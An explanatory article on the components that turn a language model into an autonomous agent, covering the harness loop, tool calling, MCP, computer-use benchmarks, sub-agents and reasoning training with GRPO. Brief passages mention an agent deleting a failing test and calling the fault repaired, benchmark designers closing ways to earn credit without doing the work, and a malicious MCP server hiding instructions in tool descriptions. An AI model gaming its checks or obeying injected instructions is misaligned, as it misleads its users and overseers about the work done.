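# From language model to autonomous agent: the components the step requires

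## What a language model does and what an agent must do

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal over many steps and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Many of today's agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have a language model at their core. A user of either can describe a fault in some software, and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the program and reports back, sometimes after hundreds of steps. The model still produces only text. Everything else the agent needs comes either from ordinary software that engineers put around the model or from further training that changes which text the model produces. How much should come from each is an open question, and the answer differs from one ability to the next.

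### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, write the model as a probability distribution over the next token, given all the tokens before it:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Given the text "I went to the", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "market" and "beach". To produce a longer passage, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

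The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, the model's weights, which are set in pretraining. The training program takes a passage from a very large collection of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable. Formally, the program tries to minimise $-\sum_i \log P_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ over the weights $\theta$. Nobody enters facts or grammar by hand. A model that has picked up some arithmetic predicts the last line of an invoice better than one that hasn't, so training favours weights that capture arithmetic.

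Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions of the same kind. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good responses written by people or other models. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes applying these three stages in this order, after a pretraining phase that ends by training the model to handle long texts. Developers can also reorder or skip stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares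 several open models, including one that went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning and a variant of Olmo 3 that skipped the supervised stage, with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

All of this changes which tokens are probable. The operation itself, text in and a distribution over the next token out, stays the same.

### What a single call leaves out

Suppose a small shop has a program that prints a monthly sales report, and the owner asks a language model to find out why the March totals are wrong and fix the problem. Given only this message, the model will return something sensible, perhaps a list of common causes such as rounding errors and duplicate rows. The actual fault is in how the program handles refunds. The shop's order file stores them as positive amounts and marks them as refunds in a separate column, but the program adds up the whole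 amount column, so each refund raises the total when it should lower it.

A model could guess this, but it can't check. The text "open orders.csv" opens nothing unless another program reads and executes it. For the same reason, the model gets no feedback on its advice. The call ends after it proposes a change, and no signal comes back if that change crashes the report.

Language models are also stateless, as Sumers and colleagues put it, meaning that they keep nothing from one call to the next. If the owner replies that the suggestion didn't work, the model receives only that reply unless the surrounding software resends the earlier exchange. Production software does this. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex resends the conversation so far with each request.

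The goal has the same weakness because it exists as words in the prompt, the text that goes into the model. Training leaves lasting tendencies in the weights, such as a tendency to give helpful answers, but these don't keep the model working on the March report after the call ends.

### The agent as a policy

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, a definition Huyen quotes in an essay adapted from the book *AI Engineering* (2025). This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, so researchers who train agents need a tighter one. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions under partial information. The shop example illustrates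 its parts.

- The state $s_t$ is everything that is true of the environment at step $t$: the contents of every file, and also the bookkeeping rules in the owner's head.
- The observation $o_t$ is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as the file it has just opened.
- The action $a_t$ is either plain text, which leaves the environment as it was, or an operation that fetches information or changes something.
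- The transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state after an action. An edit to the program changes what the next run prints.
- The reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ is a score. Typically it arrives when the task is complete, sometimes with smaller amounts for progress on the way, and is zero otherwise.

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. In a language agent the model itself is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$ because it depends on the weights. Training looks for weights that make the expected total reward large:

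$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\big]$$

The sum runs over the $T$ steps of a trajectory, the full record of one attempt, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over the attempts the policy would produce. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at step 100 is multiplied by about 0.37.

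Ordinary preference tuning fits the same scheme with $T = 1$. The model answers one prompt, and the episode ends once that response is scored. Zhang and colleagues call this case degenerate. An agent's actions, by contrast, change what comes later, and training has to use a reward at the end to improve choices made long before it.

Zhang and colleagues write the agent's choice as depending on the current observation, but when the agent sees only part of the state, the latest observation is rarely enough. For example, the file on screen at step 30 doesn't contain the owner's request from step 0. Working agents therefore condition on the accumulated record, which is why its length and handling matter so much. The reward is used in training and testing, and an agent at work in the shop usually gets observations but no score.

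### The shortest loop

An agent needs very little code beyond the model:

```
record = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    output = model(record)
    add output to record
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run(output)
        add result to record
    else:
        return output
```

A tool call is structured text that names a function and its arguments, and the program that runs this loop is called the harness. According to Bolin, Codex follows the same pattern, and the loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool call. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, likewise describes most agents as little more than models that use tools in a loop. The few lines above supply, if crudely, each thing that a single call lacks. The record holds the state, `run` carries out actions, each result goes back to the model, and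 the task stays at the top of the record while the loop runs.

In the shop, the loop and a few *tools* are enough for the first turns, in which the model outputs one call to list the files, another to open the report program and a third to show some rows of the order file. Diagnosing the error also takes *reasoning*, since no line of the code looks wrong by itself and the error appears only when the code is compared with the data. There may be rival explanations, such as a duplicated order, which would also inflate the total. Trying one explanation, dropping it and going back to the other is *search*. The yearly report may use the same function as the monthly one, so the agent also needs *planning* and some way to predict what an edit will do before making it.

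No file records whether goods bought in March and returned in April should reduce March's total or April's. Only the owner knows. An agent that guesses may write a program that passes every test but still prints the wrong totals, so an agent needs a way to detect that information is missing and ask for it.

By this time the record has grown to thousands of lines, and the owner's first message, including any conditions it set, lies far back in a *long context*. If the owner returns in June with another fault in the same program, the agent will need some form of *memory* to avoid reading everything again. The agent should also carry on after a failed test, stop when the work is done, and not delete a failing test and treat the report as repaired. Developers try to teach these habits through *training in environments* where an automatic check supplies the reward. How long the habits last is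 a question of *reliability* over long tasks, and some researchers doubt that the present *architecture* of language models can supply everything on this list.

The example is somewhat favorable to agents because code can be tested automatically, which is not true of much office work. Simon Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, points out that coding agents can run the code they write and correct their own errors. Anthropic gives the same reason for choosing software as a first field of use, noting that automated tests show whether a solution works.

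### Two early lists of components

People began trying to list the parts of an agent in 2023, when programmers first put chat models into loops like the one above. Lilian Weng (2023) reprinted the standing instructions of AutoGPT, the demonstration that drew the most attention. The instructions included twenty commands the model could use, such as "Do Nothing", and a note that its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words, so it should immediately save anything important to files.

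Weng divided the parts of such systems into planning, memory and tool use. Planning included breaking a task into subgoals and criticising one's own past actions. Short-term memory was whatever the prompt contained, and long-term memory was an external database that the agent could search. Tools supplied what the weights lacked, such as current information or the ability to run code. Researchers still study two of the weaknesses she listed, the limited context and the models' trouble with adjusting a plan after an unexpected error. Her complaint that much of the code in these demonstrations only parsed the model's badly formatted output is more dated.

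Sumers and colleagues based their scheme, CoALA, on cognitive architectures such as Soar, which were programs that imitated human problem solving with large sets of hand-written rules. CoALA keeps their division of memory. Working memory holds what the current decision needs. Episodic memory stores past experience (the March repair), semantic memory stores facts (this shop records refunds as positive amounts), and procedural memory stores ways of doing things. External actions interact with the environment, and internal actions interact with memory. Of the internal actions, retrieval reads from long-term memory, learning writes to it, and reasoning updates working memory. In each cycle the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. When the researchers used this scheme to classify five well-known agents of the time, three had no long-term memory.

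In CoALA, procedural memory includes both the code that engineers write around the model and the model's weights, so a skill can be stored in either.

### Built around the model or trained into it

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey of agent research around that choice of place. In a pipeline-based agent, handcrafted logic turns the model's output into an action, $a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$. In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is the model's policy, $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$.

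A pipeline for the shop might prompt the model for likely causes, run the tests, request a correction and pass it to a second call for review, always in that order. This fails when the fault is in the order file, because the script has no branch for that case. A model-native agent gets the task and the tools, and the model determines the sequence of steps. The survey's clearest real example is "deep research", a type of product that searches the web over many rounds and writes a report. Google's early version followed an engineered sequence of searches, while OpenAI's later version used a model trained for the whole process.

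Sang and colleagues base their argument for the shift on a lack of suitable data. The web is full of questions and answers but has few complete records of how somebody got from one to the other. A prompt with worked examples can get a model to write out steps, but it doesn't change the weights, and the behaviour tends to break down on tasks unlike the examples. Supervised fine-tuning on full trajectories would change the weights, but people can't write enough good trajectories for long tasks. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the outcome and lets the model generate the steps. Sang and colleagues trace the development of planning through reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models (trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer), and the development of tool use to OpenAI's o3.

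The identity $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$ is best read as a limit that products approach, since even a perfectly trained model needs something to execute its tool calls. Sang and colleagues admit that many practitioners still describe working agents as "90% engineering, 10% intelligence". They expect this to change over a transition from 2025 to 2027, but they base the forecast largely on an analogy with the history of the web, which is weak support. Some pipelines may also be worth keeping. Anthropic calls them workflows and recommends them for well-defined tasks, where a fixed sequence of steps is more predictable and letting the model choose the steps adds nothing.

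Agent products in 2026 combine abilities trained into the model with functions supplied by the harness, the software around it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a survey of agents early in the year, the leading models of the time (GPT-5.2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) were trained to draw up, follow and revise plans while using tools. The harness still assembled the prompt, ran the tools and enforced the permissions. Both can contribute to a single ability. In Codex, for example, the harness provides a tool named `update_plan`, and the model writes the plan that goes into it. Memory has moved least from the harness into the model. Each new session of such an agent starts with no memory of earlier ones, so Claude Code uses a progress file that one session writes and the next reads.

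## The loop, the tools and the program around the model

In the pseudocode for the shortest loop, `model(record)` and `run(output)` stand for nearly all of the work. In a real product, the harness does a lot of work around both.

### One turn in the shop

Suppose the agent has already opened the report program and found the line that adds up the amounts. Before the harness calls the model again, it assembles one long text containing the standing instructions, the owner's message, everything the model and the tools have produced so far, and a description of each available tool. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a schema listing its arguments and their types. The model's only information about which tools exist in this session comes from these descriptions.

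The next four entries in the record might look like this:

| Entry | Produced by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Model (reasoning) | The program sums the whole amount column. Refunds may be stored as positive numbers, so look at some refund rows. |
| 8 | Model (tool call) | `{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "grep -m 2 refund orders.csv"}}` |
| 9 | Harness (result) | `2026-03-04,1187,refund,45.00` and `2026-03-09,1203,refund,12.50` |
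| 10 | Model (reasoning) | Both amounts are positive, so each refund raises the total. |

Entry 8 is still only text. The harness recognises it as a call by its format, usually a special marker that the model has learned to write in front of calls. It then checks that a tool called `run_command` exists and that the arguments fit the schema. Next, it checks permissions. A harness may run a harmless search at once but ask the owner before it runs a command that deletes files. The command normally runs under a time limit in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to the rest of the machine. If the call is malformed or the command crashes, the harness adds the error message to the record as the result, and the model can try again.

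*Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this machinery to the formal model of an agent by including a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$ and an interface $\Psi$, which specifies how tool calls run and what they return. The details of $\Psi$ can affect what the model concludes. For example, if a harness cuts a long output after 200 lines without marking the cut, the model may conclude that the file ends there.

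The loop is also expensive, because the output of each step becomes part of the input of the next. If the record starts at $s$ tokens and every turn adds $k$, the model reads the following number of tokens over $n$ turns:

$$ns + k\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With $s = 5{,}000$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $n = 100$, the total is about 5.5 million tokens, although the final record is only 105,000 tokens long. With steady additions, the total grows quadratically, although Yang and colleagues call the growth exponential. Providers reduce the computation by saving and reusing the results for the unchanged beginning of the record. Harnesses reduce it by compaction, which replaces old entries with a summary.

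### Does the reasoning between actions help?

Entries 7 and 10 change nothing in the shop's files, and an agent could in principle do without them. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested what such entries contribute. It enlarged the agent's set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. An action from $\mathcal{L}$, which the paper calls a thought, returns no observation. It only extends the context on which the next choice depends, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

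The model was Google's PaLM-540B, with its weights unchanged. Its prompt contained one to six worked examples in which people had written down both thoughts and actions. Removing the actions and observations from the examples gave a version that only reasoned, and removing the thoughts gave one that only acted. Two of the tests are about facts. HotpotQA has questions that need several Wikipedia passages to answer, and FEVER has claims to confirm or refute. In the other two, the agent does household chores in a text game (ALFWorld) or uses a simulated web shop to buy a product that fits a description (WebShop).

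| Success, in % | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Both (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, and ReAct averaged 57% across all six. The gain is large when a task takes many steps. Without thoughts, the model often failed to split the task into parts or lost track of where it was.

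On HotpotQA, reasoning alone scored slightly higher than ReAct. To find out why, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. But other reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and often involved the model repeating its previous thought and action in a loop. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The best scores, 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on FEVER, came from starting with one method and switching to the other when the first gave no answer or no clear majority among repeated answers.

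Researchers dispute how much of this is due to alternating thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the examples in the prompt and attributed the performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the task. Changes as small as using synonyms could reduce performance.

That objection applies more to prompting than to the loop. Yao and colleagues also tested smaller versions of PaLM on HotpotQA. When they only prompted these models, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared. When they kept the loop the same but fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct was the best, and the fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method on the model with 62 billion.

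### Why Auto-GPT stalled

Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, put GPT-4 into much the same loop. People gave it goals like researching a market or starting a business. Many runs kept repeating steps without making progress until the user stopped paying for them.

GPT-4 had to learn the command format from the prompt because OpenAI did not release its first models fine-tuned for function calls until June 2023. The context was short, as Weng described, so the model lost access to earlier results unless it had saved them, and an agent with no record of a search is likely to run it again. Goals such as "Start a business" also had no pass-or-fail test, so the agent got no error message when it took a wrong approach.

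*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) lists the same weaknesses for early agents in general: wrong action formats, missing observations, failed calls and errors the agent never recovered from. Any of these could make the whole attempt fail. It's hard to say exactly how much each part of the system was to blame. But Codex and Claude Code get through hundreds of steps with a loop that differs little from Auto-GPT's, so most of the improvement must have come from the model and from better tools and feedback.

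### Learning to write tool calls

A model can learn to call tools from its prompt, from examples or from rewards. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) organize their survey around these three methods and expect production systems to combine them. Prompting needs no training and works immediately with new tools, but the instructions use tokens on every call and the results are unreliable on long tasks.

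Training on examples raises the question of who writes the examples. Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had the model label its own data. Take the sentence "Of 400 orders, 92 (23%) came back." The model, prompted with a few demonstrations, proposes places in such a text where a call might help, for instance `Calculator(92/400)` just before "23%". A program runs the call and gets 0.23. Then it measures how well the model predicts the words that follow, using the loss $L$ (lower is better), and keeps the call only if

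$$\min\big(L_{\text{no call}},\; L_{\text{call without result}}\big) - L_{\text{call with result}} \;\ge\; \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. A call to a calendar at the same spot would not make "23%" any easier to predict, so the program discards it. Fine-tuning on the surviving text teaches the model when to call a tool as well as how, and no person has to mark a single call as good or bad. The method has a clear limit, though. It judges each call separately by the next few words, so the model never learns to use one tool's result as the input to another or to try a second search after a bad first one.

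Later datasets came closer to what agents do. According to Hu and colleagues, ToolLLM scaled the training to thousands of real programming interfaces, Gorilla added the lookup of current documentation because interfaces change, and FireAct fine-tuned smaller open models on whole trajectories of reasoning and action. But a model that imitates successful trajectories sees few mistakes and gets little practice recovering from them. This is the main argument for the third method, reinforcement learning, where the model practises on its own calls, including its mistakes. Hu and colleagues write that ReTool, for example, trains an agent to recognise when it needs a tool and when it can answer from its own knowledge.

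### Code and shared connectors

If the shop's owner suspects that the refund error affects every month, an agent with a tool called `read_file` needs at least twelve calls to check a year. An agent that can run code can write one short script that loops over the files. Code also lets the model combine operations, store intermediate results and handle cases that the tool designers didn't anticipate. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang et al., 2024) compared code with calls in JSON or plain text across 17 models and found success rates up to 20% higher with code. However, a tool that can run anything can also damage anything, so safety depends more on the sandbox and the permissions.

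Other tools are part of an outside service, such as a calendar or an accounting system. Connecting every agent product to every service would take one adapter per pair. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to avoid this. A service offers a small program, called an MCP server, that lists its tools with their names, descriptions and schemas. The harness contains a client that fetches the list, adds the descriptions to the model's input and forwards the model's calls to the server. One server for the shop's accounting system would then work with Codex, Claude Code and any other harness that supports the protocol.

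MCP standardises how agents connect to tools, but it does not change how well the model chooses among them. Each added tool description takes up tokens, and because the text comes from a third party, a malicious server can hide instructions in it. OSWorld-MCP (2025) tests how well agents choose tools in a desktop environment where they can use MCP tools as well as the screen.

### Working through the screen

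Much software has no interface for other programs, so an agent has to use it the way a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click at given coordinates or a string to type, and after a short pause the harness sends the next screenshot. This gives the agent access to almost any program, but each small operation can take a whole turn, and the screen may change between the screenshot and the click.

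On short tasks this now works well. Tasks in OSWorld, the standard test, take a person about two minutes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that reported scores for several recent models are above the human level on its revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Those scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle an afternoon of office work, so Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0*, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

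One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent reads the guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with charges on a bank's website and recovers the employee's details from an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. There is also an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. Another language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. The emails, bank records and other files agree where they should, and the researchers host their own copies of the websites, so every agent meets the same conditions.

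A program scores the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Language models judge some of these checkpoints, such as whether an edited image looks right, but the checkpoints they judge account for only 11.5% of the total score. Two people worked through each task to confirm that it was solvable, and the team searched for ways to earn credit without doing the work. In a task that requires the shortest walking route, for instance, a check of only the waypoints would also accept a driving route.

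Checkpoint results can be added up in two ways, which give very different impressions. Full completion counts the tasks on which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score, as Epoch AI defines it, is the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied per task. An agent that prepares an expense claim correctly except for attaching the wrong receipt may get 90% partial credit, even though the claim will be returned to the user.

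The best configuration in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. In a comparison that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, no model fully completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

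Yuan and colleagues say that agents handled the screen and the code well enough but were bad at keeping track of the whole task. They dropped conditions the user had set, missed messages that came in halfway, guessed when they should have asked, and left out final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, programming interfaces and files, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 put 37% into these and 37% into the screen. The analysis uses only one run per model, so these profiles are descriptive and can't show which style works better.

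Scores have risen a lot since June. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, has a leaderboard on its *Computer Use* page, and Steel, which sells browser software for agents, tracks companies' own claims. The first row below comes from the paper, and the other figures are from these two sites as of late November 2026.

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Who ran it, and how |
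|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Second entry on the same leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The two entries for Claude Opus 5 list the same settings, and the leaderboard has no explanation for the 13-point gap between them. They may come from different releases of the benchmark, since the August release changed both tasks and grading, but that is a guess. It seems safest to say that the best agents fully complete somewhere between 30% and 45% of these tasks.

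OpenAI reports higher scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. Steel identifies both as partial scores on the offline part of the August release, so they shouldn't be ranked with the 20.6%. According to *RSIAgent* (2026), the offline part has 82 of the 108 tasks.

### Handing work to sub-agents

An agent can also start a sub-agent, which is a second loop with its own record, by making a tool call that contains a written assignment. When the sub-agent finishes, the harness returns its report as the result of that call. The main agent's record then grows by one report instead of by everything the sub-agent read. Several sub-agents can work at the same time.

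*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans a piece of web research, gives parts of it to sub-agents that search in parallel, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents did about 90% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. But the system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the differences in performance on a web-search benchmark. So the sub-agents may have helped largely because they let the system use more tokens than fit into one record. A comparison with unequal token budgets can't separate this effect from the benefit of dividing the work.

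*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) controlled for this by comparing a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, across 180 configurations with matched tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors separately, a centrally coordinated group did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. In the shop, twenty branches with separate order files would suit twenty sub-agents, but finding the refund error takes a single chain of reasoning, and splitting it would leave the code with one agent and the data with another.

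Many failures start with how tasks are assigned to agents. Early versions of Anthropic's system started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and vague instructions led several of them to do the same search. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures recorded in several popular multi-agent systems into 14 types. Some come from the design, as when an agent ignores its role or doesn't recognize when to stop. Others arise between agents, as when one doesn't pass on a fact that another needs or disregards what it was told. The rest are failures of checking, as when the system stops too early or a reviewing agent approves work that is wrong. Single agents make several of these mistakes too, but information can also get lost at each handover between agents.

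In all of these systems engineers wrote the rules for delegation. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, instead trained a model to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "agent swarm" in which reinforcement learning changes only the coordinating model. The sub-agents stay fixed, so that a good or bad outcome can be attributed to the coordination. Early in training the reward includes a bonus for running sub-agents in parallel, because the coordinator otherwise tends to do everything in sequence. Moonshot itself reports up to 100 sub-agents on one task and running times up to 4.5 times shorter, though a shorter running time doesn't mean the system uses fewer tokens.

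### How much the harness adds

The way to measure what a harness adds is to compare two working harnesses running the same model. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, allows this because it has its own harness, Terminus 2, which is used to run different companies' models.

| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | In its developer's harness | In Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
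| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

The developer's harness adds 5.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.7 for Claude Fable 5. The stated margins of error are a little over two points on each figure, so the second gap could be chance. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 inside Claude Code adds 4.2 points, so the choice of harness matters about as much here as a change of model. The ranking also depends on the harness, as GPT-5.5 is marginally ahead in the first column and behind in the second. The developers may also have trained their models in their own harnesses, in which case part of the gain comes from the training.

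A single change to the tools can matter as much. In *OSWorld 2.0*, letting Claude Opus 4.7 send several actions at once, instead of waiting for a new screenshot after each, raised full completion from 13.9% to 18.2% and halved the number of turns. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about two points from the same change. Outside coding, a model's scores can differ more between harnesses. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT (16 tasks against 8). The ARC Prize Foundation measured a far larger gap between two harnesses on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

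Changing the model usually affects results more than changing the tools. When the models in *OSWorld 2.0* took one action at a time, their scores ranged from 2.8% for Qwen 3.7-Plus to 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. A good harness can perhaps double a weak result, and on the command line it adds a few points to a strong one. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the gap between Auto-GPT and the agents of 2026.

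## Training a model to reason before it answers

Entry 7 in the shop's record, the note that refunds might be stored as positive numbers, changed no file, but it determined what the agent looked at next. Such text is called a chain of thought. In 2023, developers got models to write it by putting instructions or worked examples in the prompt. The models behind the agents of 2026 write it without such prompting, sometimes for thousands of tokens, because training has made it more likely.

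### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, using the output of the layer below. The number of steps that must happen one after another in a single pass is therefore about equal to the number of layers. A model with 60 layers has 60 such steps whether the question is ten words or ten pages long.

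Some problems need more stages as they get longer. Suppose a text describes five cups in a row, lists 1,000 swaps, such as "first and fourth", and asks for the final order. The obvious method updates the order 1,000 times. Combining swaps in parallel takes fewer stages, but as far as anyone knows the number still has to grow with the list. If a model writes down the new order after each swap, each pass only has to read the previous order from the text and update it once. The written tokens carry information from the model's last layer back to its first.

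*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much expressive power a transformer gains from writing tokens before its answer. The number of tokens it may write is given as a function of the input length $n$.

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. This excludes the cups, and also checking whether one-way streets connect two places. |
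| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more. The street problem stays out of reach. |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups. |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (the class P). |

The exclusions depend on standard but unproved conjectures of complexity theory. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take too much computation to be practical. Still, the theory agrees with tests they cite, in which GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent steps in a problem grew longer.

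If reasoning helps because each step builds on earlier ones, many separate short attempts shouldn't be a good substitute. The Chinese company DeepSeek compared the two approaches in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on its R1 model. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single long answer. R1 had also been through training that GPT-4o lacked, so the length of its reasoning can't explain the whole gap.

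Nothing in the proof requires the intermediate tokens to be readable, and some researchers are trying to get models to reason without words.

### From a prompt to a training method

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022. Wei and colleagues put worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" often worked without examples. With either method, the model writes the kind of explanation people write, but it gets no signal about which explanations lead to right answers.

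STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in the same year, supplied that signal. A model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question. STaR keeps the chains that led to correct answers, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats with the improved model. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. People only need to write the first few examples of reasoning.

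STaR is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its weakness is that it discards wrong answers, so the model never learns to avoid the reasoning that produced them. An easy question that the model always gets right also contributes as much to training as a hard one that it got right once.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes "large-scale reinforcement learning" that taught the model to use its chain of thought. The company wrote that o1 learned through this training to recognise and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, and 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts.

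OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the computation used in training and one against the computation used while answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both, but the charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much computation. Reasoning also didn't help with every task. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version, to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

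### One training step, worked through

The general method is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It requires questions whose answers a program can check, and a model that gets at least some of them right. DeepSeek used the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto standard for this kind of training. One GRPO training step goes as follows.

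1. The program takes a question $q$ and has the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, write $G$ separate answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, each with its own chain of thought. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one. For code it runs a set of tests.
3. The program compares each answer with the rest of its group. It takes the mean $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards and calculates the answer's advantage:

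$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r) / \sigma$$

4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If only the first of four answers in a group is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one would get $-1.73$. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest effect, which fixes the second fault in STaR.

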